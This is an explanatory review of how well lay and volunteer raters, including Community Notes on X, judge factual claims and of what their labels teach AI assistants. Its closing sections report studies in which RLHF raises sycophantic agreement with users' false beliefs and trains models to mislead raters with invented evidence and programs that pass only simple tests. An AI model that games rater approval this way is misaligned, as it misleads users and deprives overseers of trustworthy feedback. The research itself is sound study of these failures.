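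A developer could send a claim to a specialist whenever lay raters disagree about it. The climate ratings suggest that this would catch some claims that experts also dispute. It would miss popular misconceptions, because most raters agree about them, and Roitero and colleagues warn that agreement among workers was not a strong signal of quality. To find those errors, the developer would also have to send specialists some claims that the raters all agree about.

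## Volunteer fact-checking on public platforms

Fact-checkers on social media are unpaid volunteers who choose what to check, whereas in the experiments on news and health claims, researchers chose the items and usually paid people to check them. The largest volunteer program is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, which began in January 2021 as an American pilot called Birdwatch. Other companies have since copied the idea. *Trust the crowd* (Vu and Saling, 2026) dates YouTube's pilot to June 2024, Meta's announcement to January 2025 and TikTok's version to April 2025.

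### How Community Notes scores a note

A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note explaining why, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X shows it under the post only if its score is high enough. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, explain that newcomers can only rate notes at first, and can write them once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict.

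Raters therefore judge someone else's explanation rather than the post itself. They may rate a note as helpful because it is accurate, but also because it is clear, neutral in tone or well sourced.

Under an early rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which a politically united group of raters could achieve on its own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which they developed at Twitter. It predicts how rater u will rate note n:

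predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The helpfulness that these terms don't explain is i_n, the note's score. The method is a form of matrix factorization, which approximates a large table (here, of raters and notes) with a few numbers for each row and column. It infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, so it needs no information about anyone's party.

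The algorithm chooses the numbers that minimize this quantity, added up over all ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 · (f_u² + f_n²)

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, and the other two penalize large values. Because the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. In the 2022 version, a note is rated helpful if its score is at least 0.40, not helpful if its score is −0.08 or less, and "needs more ratings" if its score is in between.

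Suppose left-wing raters sit at −1 on the viewpoint scale and right-wing raters at +1, μ is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. Two notes each get six ratings, all "helpful". The first note's ratings all come from the left, and the second's come equally from both sides. Minimizing the formula gives the first note a score of 0.08 and the second 0.43, so only the second would appear in public. The first scores lower because viewpoint can account for most of its approval, but can't account for approval from both sides. If the second note's three right-wing raters had called it unhelpful instead, its score would be 0.

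The score measures helpfulness across viewpoints, not truth. Averaging ratings from a balanced paid crowd is meant to cancel the two sides' opposite errors, while this rule usually withholds a verdict when the sides disagree. Neither method removes an error that both sides share. If left and right both believed a false statistic in the second note, the note would still score 0.43. The rule may also keep an accurate note from appearing if one side rejects it.

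The 2022 version also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time and people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half the raters. Like other methods that weight raters by agreement, they can penalize someone who rightly rejects a popular falsehood. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that, after accounting for ideology, the model gives the remaining raters equal influence regardless of quality.

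X has since added variants of the model for new regions, smaller language communities and certain topics. But according to *Two Fault Lines*, the model's official version still places viewpoints on a single scale. It may therefore miss partisan approval when a dispute does not follow the main political divide.

Twitter tested the new rule in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. Those who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans found the new selection about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules, and Democrats about three. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), outside evaluators likewise found 80 notes from after the change more helpful on average than 80 from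 before it. Neither test measured whether the notes were accurate, and a persuasive false note could also have changed readers' minds.

### Do volunteers agree with experts?

Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, compared Birdwatch with professional fact-checkers, using data from before the new scoring rule. By September 2021, volunteers had written notes on 11,871 tweets, marking each tweet as misleading or not misleading. With the help of software and Mechanical Turk workers, the researchers matched 2,208 of these tweets to published fact-checks of similar claims. The fact-checkers had reached a clear verdict on 1,793 of them. Where a tweet had several notes, the researchers used the majority's label:

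| Fact-checkers' verdict | Volunteers: misleading | Volunteers: not misleading | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |

The volunteers and fact-checkers agreed on 1,492 tweets, or 83%, but marking every tweet "misleading" would have matched the fact-checkers 89% of the time, because they had rejected most of the claims. With ties excluded, kappa is about 0.06, barely better than chance. The volunteers called 170 of the 200 credible tweets misleading.

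Some of these disagreements are not real errors. President Biden once joked that he had entered the Senate 120 years ago, and a tweet presented the joke as a serious claim. The volunteer called the tweet misleading, while the fact-checkers confirmed that Biden had said the words, so both were right. Other tweets contained two claims, and the volunteer and the fact-checker had judged different ones. People also mostly write notes on tweets they already consider misleading, so the table shows little about how the same volunteers would label a random set of true and false claims. It also shows little about large crowds, since most of the tweets had only one or two notes. The other 9,663 tweets had no matching fact-check.

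Volunteers in Taiwan came much closer to the professionals' verdicts. On Cofacts, a site founded in 2017, people submit suspicious messages and volunteers reply with a verdict and an explanation. Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, matched these replies to articles by two professional organizations that covered the same claim within 45 days. They excluded claims that the professionals had checked before anyone asked about them on Cofacts, so that the volunteers could not copy the answer. The two groups agreed on 317 of the remaining 321 claims with clear verdicts, or 98.8%.

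Again, most of the claims were false, so calling all of them false would have scored 96.3%. But the volunteers recognized all 12 claims that the professionals had rated true, and kappa was about 0.85. The four disagreements were partly due to timing or labelling. In one, about a weather warning, both sides were right when they answered.

The Taiwanese result is nevertheless weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds. One account wrote about 48% of all replies on Cofacts, and eight others wrote another third. The most active account also supplied 222 of the 363 answers in the accuracy comparison, and most requests in the wider set matched to professional fact-checks had only one answer. The study therefore mainly measured the accuracy of a few experienced volunteers, not the combined judgment of many people. Only 2.4% of the volunteers' fact-checks had a professional match, and professionals may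 have picked the claims that were easiest to settle.

Experts can avoid the matching problem by checking the notes themselves. A team led from the University of California San Diego did this for notes on COVID-19 vaccines in a study published in the medical journal JAMA. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 657 of the 45,783 notes from the first year after the program's public launch were about these vaccines. The reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, examined a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They rated 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. Before resolving their differences, the reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time.

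This study is the best evidence that volunteers can write accurate notes on a technical subject. It measured how often notes were right, but not how often volunteers caught false posts. One of its researchers said that the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation", and another said that only a fraction of misleading vaccine posts got a note.

### How much volunteers rely on professionals

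Volunteers may agree with professional fact-checkers partly because they read their work. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that reached helpful status and 1% among those rated not helpful. Notes on conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were especially likely to cite fact-checkers.

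Stewart and colleagues found that a smaller share of notes cited fact-checkers, 3.2% of 671,358 notes in all languages between September 2024 and June 2025. They counted only organizations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, while Borenstein and colleagues also counted links whose address mentioned a fact-check. Of the notes that cited a certified organization, 12.7% reached helpful status, compared with 8.1% of the others. Italian notes cited fact-checkers most often among the major languages, at 11.2%, but those that did were slightly less likely to reach helpful status than Italian notes in general.

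Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checking. Links to fact-checks alone don't establish this, because 93% of helpful notes contain none, though volunteers may use fact-checks without citing them or cite news reports that draw on them. The figures also don't show that linking to a fact-check makes a note more helpful, since fact-checkers may have covered the claims that people already find easiest to agree on.

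Volunteers' dependence on professional fact-checkers is clearer in Taiwan. When professionals had already checked a claim, volunteers linked directly to one of two fact-checking organizations in 454 of 897 matched cases. They typically answered these claims within 17 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for claims that no professional ever checked. Repeating a known verdict is useful on social media, where old rumors keep returning.

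### Biased choices and missing verdicts

Volunteers' politics can influence what they choose to rate. Wojcik and colleagues cite earlier research in which Birdwatch contributors tended to rate content from the opposing political side and pass over their own side's. Pröllochs (2022) found in *Community-Based Fact-Checking on Twitter's Birdwatch Platform* that volunteers were more likely to check influential politicians of both parties. They also agreed less about notes on accounts with many followers, and more often called those notes incorrect or argumentative.

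Biased targeting affects which notes get a verdict, though it does not necessarily make notes inaccurate. The scoring rule needs ratings from both sides, so a correct note that only one side rates may stay hidden, like the first note in the example above.

Simulations suggest that such gaps matter a lot. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that when 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the scoring algorithm wrongly withheld only 1.3% of helpful notes. In more realistic simulations, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, it withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in every condition tested. These figures depend on assumptions about how raters behave, but the problem can arise even when no one cheats.

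Some volunteers try to influence the outcome. Saeed and colleagues compared raters' opinions of the sources in 656 notes with scores from a service in which journalists assess websites. In 238 cases, most raters called the sources poor although the journalists had scored them highly. One note on a claim that Joe Biden was president "in name only" linked to PolitiFact and the Associated Press, and 12 of its 14 raters called those sources unreliable.

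The newer rule makes it harder for one side to publish a note alone, but a determined group can still block a note by withholding its agreement. Columbia Journalism Review found people organizing on Telegram, a messaging app, to push notes that had been rated helpful back to "needs more ratings", a status that hides them from the public. Paid raters with no stake in a post have much less reason to do this.

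Most notes get no verdict. Of the 1.5 million notes volunteers had written by January 2025, Borenstein and colleagues count 135,000 rated helpful, 51,000 rated not helpful and 1.3 million undecided. They cite an average of 15.5 hours for notes to reach the required agreement, a long time for a viral post. The share of notes rated helpful has also broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

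The share of undecided notes also varied by language. In the data that Stewart and colleagues analyzed, it was 88% for English, 75% for Serbian and 93% for Polish. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes, even though X uses other versions of the algorithm to help smaller communities reach verdicts.

An undecided note may still be accurate. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation had not won enough agreement to be published. A developer who treated all unpublished notes as incorrect would mislabel many accurate ones. Using only published notes would avoid this mistake but leave out many of the politically contested claims on which an assistant most needs reliable labels.

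### Using the ratings to train or guide AI

Despite these gaps, Community Notes has a large public record of ratings from people who often disagree, which developers usually lack. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using this record to train language models to write notes, while leaving the ratings to humans, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Several of them work on Community Notes at X.

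The proposal adapts RLHF. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The developer would combine those predictions into the note's expected score, i_n, and train the writing model to produce notes with high expected scores. A note that only one political side approved of would earn little reward, whereas ordinary RLHF often relies on comparisons by a small group of raters, whose majority may share a political lean.

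Li and colleagues did not train a model this way, so their paper offers no evidence about whether the method works. They warn that a model could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. In the earlier example, with μ at 0.5 and without the penalties, a false note that 90% of each side would find helpful scores 0.4. An accurate note that 90% of one side but only 30% of the other would find helpful scores 0.1, so training would favor the false note. The reward is closer to a politically balanced preference label than to a correctness label, and a developer who wants accuracy would need to check it separately.

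Li and colleagues also expect models to end up writing bland, inoffensive notes. They suggest an extra reward for new styles or approaches, which may reduce blandness but would not make the notes more accurate.

X has meanwhile begun to use human feedback in a more limited way. Since February 2026, its language model Grok has drafted "collaborative notes", which contributors rate and comment on. The system can then use their suggestions to write a new version of the same note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions up to May 2026, on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The study did not test whether training a model on the feedback would improve its later notes.

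The last version of a note scored significantly higher than the first on average, and notes with more revisions improved more, though a note's score often fell from one version to the next. De and colleagues credit human feedback for the improvement. Part of it may be chance, however, because the system replaces notes more readily when raters have judged them unhelpful. A note whose first score was unusually low by chance would tend to score higher the next time even if the revision changed little. The raters also changed, since only 41% of those who rated a first version rated the second.

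Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes achieved helpful status and reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by humans alone. One likely reason is that they had few raters, with a median of five per note compared with 23 for human notes. The posts they addressed may also have been harder or less popular, since 76.5% of those posts had attracted no other note.

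The study measured helpfulness, so it can't show whether revision made the notes more accurate. Almost half the suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. Checkable suggestions were more likely to enter the next draft, but they did not predict a larger rise in the helpfulness score in the 285 revisions the researchers could analyze. Complaints about whether a post needed a note and suggestions about formatting did predict a rise.

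## How well lay raters catch errors in assistants' answers

Jain and colleagues ran the most direct test of lay raters on an assistant's claims. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then named Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from a reply about why some lakes are green. In the first round, 475 people from Prolific researched the sentences online without AI help, giving each sentence about 5.5 ratings.

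The reference label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people from a separate pool, trained to verify facts, who judged it accurate or inaccurate. Lay raters had more options, but the researchers counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate". A rater who could not find a source for a true sentence and called it unsupported was therefore marked wrong. "Can't confidently assess" always counted as a mistake.

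Individual raters matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote 80.6%. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to search the web and quote evidence, matched them 87.7% of the time.

These percentages don't show how many false sentences the raters caught, because Jain and colleagues don't report how many sentences were false. If 80% were accurate, someone who marked every sentence accurate would score almost as high as the crowd. The study also doesn't report how often one trained verifier agreed with the other two, so the crowd's score can't be compared with a trained verifier's.

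### Why voting helped less than expected

By the formula in Condorcet's jury theorem, if five independent raters are each right 75.1% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote was about nine percentage points less accurate. The gap may be closer to five points, because an appendix to the study lists the same majority vote's accuracy as 84.7%, without explaining the discrepancy.

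A mix of good and bad raters cannot explain the gap. If raters receive sentences at random, each vote has a 75.1% chance of being right, whether the raters are all similar or some are careful and others careless.

Ties explain part of the shortfall in the crowd's accuracy. With six independent raters of this quality, 13% of votes would end three to three. The crowd would be 90% accurate if a coin toss settled these ties, but Jain and colleagues counted every tie as "inaccurate". If 80% of the sentences were accurate, that rule would lower the crowd's accuracy to about 86%. Only sentences with an even number of ratings can tie, so the rule would lower accuracy over the whole set by perhaps two or three points.

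Most of the remaining gap probably comes from sentences that mislead many raters at once. Suppose each rater has an 85% chance of being right on four-fifths of the sentences and a 35% chance on the rest. Their average accuracy is 75%, but a majority of five is right only 83% of the time, between the study's two figures. Adding more raters would lower this towards 80%.

The sentences varied in difficulty. The crowd's majority was right on 71% of the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, compared with about 82% of the others. Some of those 280 may have been merely hard, with raters slightly more likely to be right than wrong, in which case a larger crowd would help. But five or six ratings per sentence are too few to distinguish hard sentences from misleading ones, which most raters would get wrong.

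Errors in the reference labels may also have lowered the crowd's score. If each trained verifier was right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority label would be wrong on about 3% of sentences.

Practice improved the accuracy of individual raters more than that of the majority vote. In a later round with the same pool, individual raters working without AI help were 82.7% accurate, though some weaker raters may have left by then. The majority vote, with about 3.6 ratings per sentence, was 85.8% accurate. A majority vote of three such raters would have been 92% accurate if their errors were independent, so voting produced only about a third of the gain that independent errors would have allowed.

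Extra pay did little to improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, not a significant difference. The bonus did seem to help on the sentences the AI rater had misjudged, where accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, but this result was barely significant.

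### Many claims and few errors

Rating an assistant's answer takes more work than rating a headline, because one answer can contain many claims. Jain's raters completed about 25 ratings an hour. At that rate, collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence for an eight-sentence answer would take about 1.75 hours of paid work. If the majority rating is right for 80.6% of sentences and errors are independent across sentences, all eight sentences would be judged correctly in only 18% of such answers.

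False claims are probably also rarer in assistants' answers than in the news experiments, where many articles came from unreliable sites or from posts that an algorithm had flagged. If one sentence in 20 is false, and a crowd judges both true and false sentences with 80.6% accuracy, it would mark about 22% of all sentences inaccurate, and fewer than one in five of those sentences would be false.

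People may err more on false sentences than on true ones. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Their annotators were AI researchers, medical professionals and students training for medical professions, so they should have had an advantage over an ordinary lay crowd. The annotators rated each answer's overall accuracy, then looked for errors in each section. GPT-5 also checked each section. When annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers recruited through Prolific reviewed the section.

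Individual annotators caught only about 20% of the errors that these reviewers confirmed, and even medical professionals caught a small share. GPT-5 caught 71% of the errors confirmed by the medical experts and 80% of those confirmed by the fact-checkers. The comparison favors GPT-5, because the reviewers saw sections chosen partly from its flags. But new runs of GPT-5 and runs of Gemini played no part in that selection, and they also caught far more errors than an individual annotator.

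The reviewers' judgments were not fully reliable either. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because both called nearly everything an error (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05). The reviewers also read the comments from GPT-5 and the annotators, so a persuasive but wrong comment could have swayed them.

If raters miss four errors out of five, a majority vote will catch even fewer errors than a single rater. Three independent raters who each have a 20% chance of noticing an error would catch it by majority only 10% of the time, and five would catch it 6% of the time. If a developer treated a section as suspect whenever any one of the five flagged it, they would catch 67% of errors but also get more false alarms. In Cecil and Freedman's data, individual flags were usually right (75% or 87% of the time, depending on the reviewers), so having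 specialists check every flag looks more promising than counting votes.

Rating whole answers is faster, but raters miss errors. When every annotator gave an answer of three or more sections the top accuracy rating, at least one section usually still contained an error. A developer who used those ratings as correctness labels would train a reward model to give high scores to answers with such errors.

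### Fluent and confident wording

Raters can't judge an assistant's answers by their publisher, and its true and false sentences usually sound alike. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of people who had encountered false claims from language models named poor content quality as the main sign that a claim was false. That sign is of little use when a false answer is coherent and well written.

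In 2023, Hosking and colleagues studied how such impressions affect ratings. They had Prolific workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Other workers marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's quality score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

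Raters may give factual errors little weight partly because they don't notice them. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants rated a language model lower after search results showed them that its answers were wrong.

To test whether workers could judge facts separately from other qualities, Hosking and colleagues included texts that a model had written in reply to a different request. A guide to making gin, for example, is irrelevant to a user who asked how to fix a bicycle, but it is no less accurate. The workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often. They were paying attention, since they scored the mismatched text lower than the other one in over 97% of pairs. Their poor impression of the whole text seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

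The researchers then instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, and checked some of the texts for errors themselves. The results below leave out texts in which the model refused to answer:

| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
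| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. A reward model trained on its labels would tend to favor assertive answers, even though they contained the most errors. Cautious texts may have had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers labeled only a sample of the texts themselves and caution that their labels were not strictly unbiased, but small labeling errors could not explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

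Style affected quality ratings too. Workers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, and they gave higher quality scores to texts that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

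These models are old, and raters may respond differently to current assistants, which make fewer obvious mistakes. Many assistants now also cite sources, which could mislead raters in a similar way if they assume a linked claim is accurate without opening the link.

Raters still make many mistakes when the answers' style doesn't show which one is more accurate. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions, then planted one to three factual errors in one answer of each pair. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the worse answer gave the tower nine stories instead of eight and mentioned sabotage as a possible cause of its lean. Both answers were about equally long and fluent.

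Three non-expert annotators called 18% of answer pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest. If they had guessed on the ties, their overall accuracy would have been about 72%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Style is only part of the problem, because people also overlook a wrong number or name in an otherwise correct answer.

### Lay raters and automatic fact-checkers

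An AI rater can check every number and name without tiring, but its accuracy depends heavily on how developers set it up. GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time on the same pairs when Findeis and colleagues asked only which answer was better. It reached 78% with longer instructions that also had it write its own answer for comparison. Adding web search raised its accuracy to about 80%, slightly above the human annotators' 76.8%.

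The search tool followed SAFE, a method researchers introduced in 2024. SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and searches the web for evidence. This suits long answers, where a person may stop checking after the first few claims. According to Findeis and colleagues, SAFE's developers found that it sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators.

AI raters are sometimes only slightly more accurate than people. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers and language models mark errors in texts such as weather forecasts and football reports by checking them against the underlying data. The workers had first passed a qualifying test. The researchers reviewed samples of the marks and judged 45.3% of the workers' marks and 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct. The models' sample also included a task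 on propaganda, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The workers cost about $500 per thousand texts, compared with $3.60 for one of the better models.

AI raters also miss errors. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), the best of six models missed nearly 30% of the false or unsupported content in real conversations, and four missed at least half.

Human labels can also make an AI rater look worse than it is. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which their annotators agreed as the answer key, 2% of GPT-5's error flags appeared to be right. After medical experts or fact-checkers reviewed the disputed sections, the figure was 90%. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found a similar problem in existing datasets, where 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. When a language model disagreed with a label at over 95% confidence, the label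 was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A developer who tests an AI rater against lay labels should therefore have specialists examine the disagreements before concluding that the AI is wrong.

### Inattentive raters and raters who use AI

Some raters barely read what they are judging. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 Prolific workers to compare hotels' descriptions with short advertisements that a language model had written for them. All the workers were native English speakers with approval rates above 90%. Two of each worker's ten items were attention checks, one of which promised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% passed, although passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

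The workers also flagged too many passages. When in-house specialists examined 60 of the flagged passages, they found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description assumed the model had made it up. Hosking's workers and Cecil and Freedman's annotators instead missed too many errors. The difference may lie in the task, since a detail missing from a supplied text looks invented, while someone who checks a claim against general knowledge or the web may accept it unless they find something that contradicts it.

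Inattention also varies between tasks. In an earlier set of ratings of similar hotel advertisements, about two-thirds of the workers passed a single attention check. A platform's approval ratings don't guarantee careful work, so developers have to include checks in each new task.

Inattentive raters who click at random add only rater noise to a crowd's verdict. But if most inattentive raters click "accurate" to finish quickly, they create a shared error that lets false claims through.

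Raters may also get their answers from an AI. Kasner and colleagues, citing research from 2023, expect crowd workers to rely increasingly on language models. This could make the ratings more accurate but less useful as an independent check. If three of every five raters copied the verdict of Jain's AI rater, the majority would be right 87.7% of the time, up from 80.6%, but it would repeat all of the AI's mistakes.

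The danger is greatest when raters consult the model whose answers they are judging, or a closely related one. In another of Findeis's experiments, AI raters based on OpenAI's models compared correct computer programs with faulty ones by GPT-4. Without tools to run the code, they chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI raters may have favored text like their own. If human raters pass on such verdicts, a developer would record the AI's preference for its own mistakes as human judgment.

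Attention checks won't reveal this kind of copying, because AI models can pass them. Two of the three models that Schmidtová and colleagues tried passed the checks on the hotel task. A developer could instead include some claims that popular assistants are known to misjudge and look for raters who repeatedly give the same wrong verdicts as the assistants.

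## What models learn from lay correctness labels

Raters' mistakes affect an assistant only if training passes them on. Some mistakes nearly vanish during training, while others become more common in the assistant's answers than they were in the labels.

### Random and shared errors in the labels

Suppose a developer has many correct answers, which should be labelled 1, and many incorrect ones, which should be labelled 0, and rater noise flips a quarter of the labels at random. The correct answers then have an average label of 0.75 and the incorrect ones 0.25. This gap is half what it would be with perfect labels, but a reward model trained on enough of the noisy labels would still rank the answers the same way. With only 100 labels for each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.06.

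The two kinds of mistake don't have to be equally common. If raters reject a share a of the correct answers and accept a share b of the incorrect ones, the gap is 1 − a − b, which is positive when a + b is less than 1. If they reject 10% of correct answers and accept 60% of incorrect ones, the gap is still 0.3.

Suppose 70% of raters believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. An answer that repeats this gets an average label of 0.7, and an answer that denies it gets 0.3, so the correct answer scores 0.4 lower. A majority vote makes this worse, because a majority of 25 raters would be wrong 98% of the time. Collecting more labels only makes the reward model more likely to rank the false answer higher.

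The first example assumes that the flips are unrelated to anything the model can detect in the text, such as fluency. It also assumes that the developer has enough labels on each kind of question and stops training before the model memorizes individual mistakes. The second example assumes that raters don't look the claim up and that the reward model has no information about the Great Wall except what the labels imply. That last assumption is often false, because language models have already been trained on a great deal of text before they are trained on labels.

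Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a student model learning from weaker supervisors inherits only the part of their error that it can represent. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two imagined worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. If raters are harsher when they are tired, the student will average out that error because the text contains no sign of their tiredness. But it can learn a bias in favor of confident wording, which is present in the text.

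Li and Cai also prove that a developer cannot always tell from unlabelled data which situation applies. Disagreements among supervisors show how each one differs from the group, but not what error they all share, so the developer needs some labels known to be correct. The proofs cover only models whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

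### How training strengthens a bias

The reward model is only an intermediate step. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens when a developer then trains an assistant to score highly. They focus on prompts in which the user states a false belief, and on whether the assistant agrees with it. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, and their result reduces to

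odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β · gap)

The gap is how much higher the agreeing answers score, and β is how strongly the developer prioritizes high scores over keeping the assistant close to its original behavior.

If 70% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly scores that answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other. An assistant that agreed half the time before training would then agree 70% of the time with β at 1, and 93% with β at 3. This amplification is helpful when raters' errors are only random. If 75% of raters choose the correct answer, training with β at 3 raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 96%.

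The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed with the false belief before training. If it did so in only 0.1% of its answers, it would still do so in only about 1.3% after the strongest training in this example.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of several answers, generating more candidates increased agreement with the user on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

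Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the simple case above, the right penalty equals the gap. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false to apply it, so the method still needs a source of correctness labels. They did not test the penalty in training.

### When assistants learn to convince raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge their answers from before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

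The 35 raters for the reading task came from Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, so they were closer to specialists than to lay raters. Raters on both tasks earned a bonus for correct judgments.

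Wen and colleagues used three rewards. Two came from reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The third, for programming, depended on whether the program passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests available for each problem. This was meant to imitate the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

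| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. False acceptances increased by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the first reward and by 18.3 points on programming. With the first reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of all answers after RLHF, up from 42.9% and above the 50% expected from random guessing.

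The raters kept trying after RLHF, using the full three minutes on reading questions, as they had before, and spending slightly longer on programs. The model's arguments were now more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the raters' own tests. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

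Later work has cast doubt on what caused these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how plausible its argument sounded.

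Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model and complete passages, and having the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text explains much of the difference but perhaps not all of it. They did not retrain the programming model, for which about 30% of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

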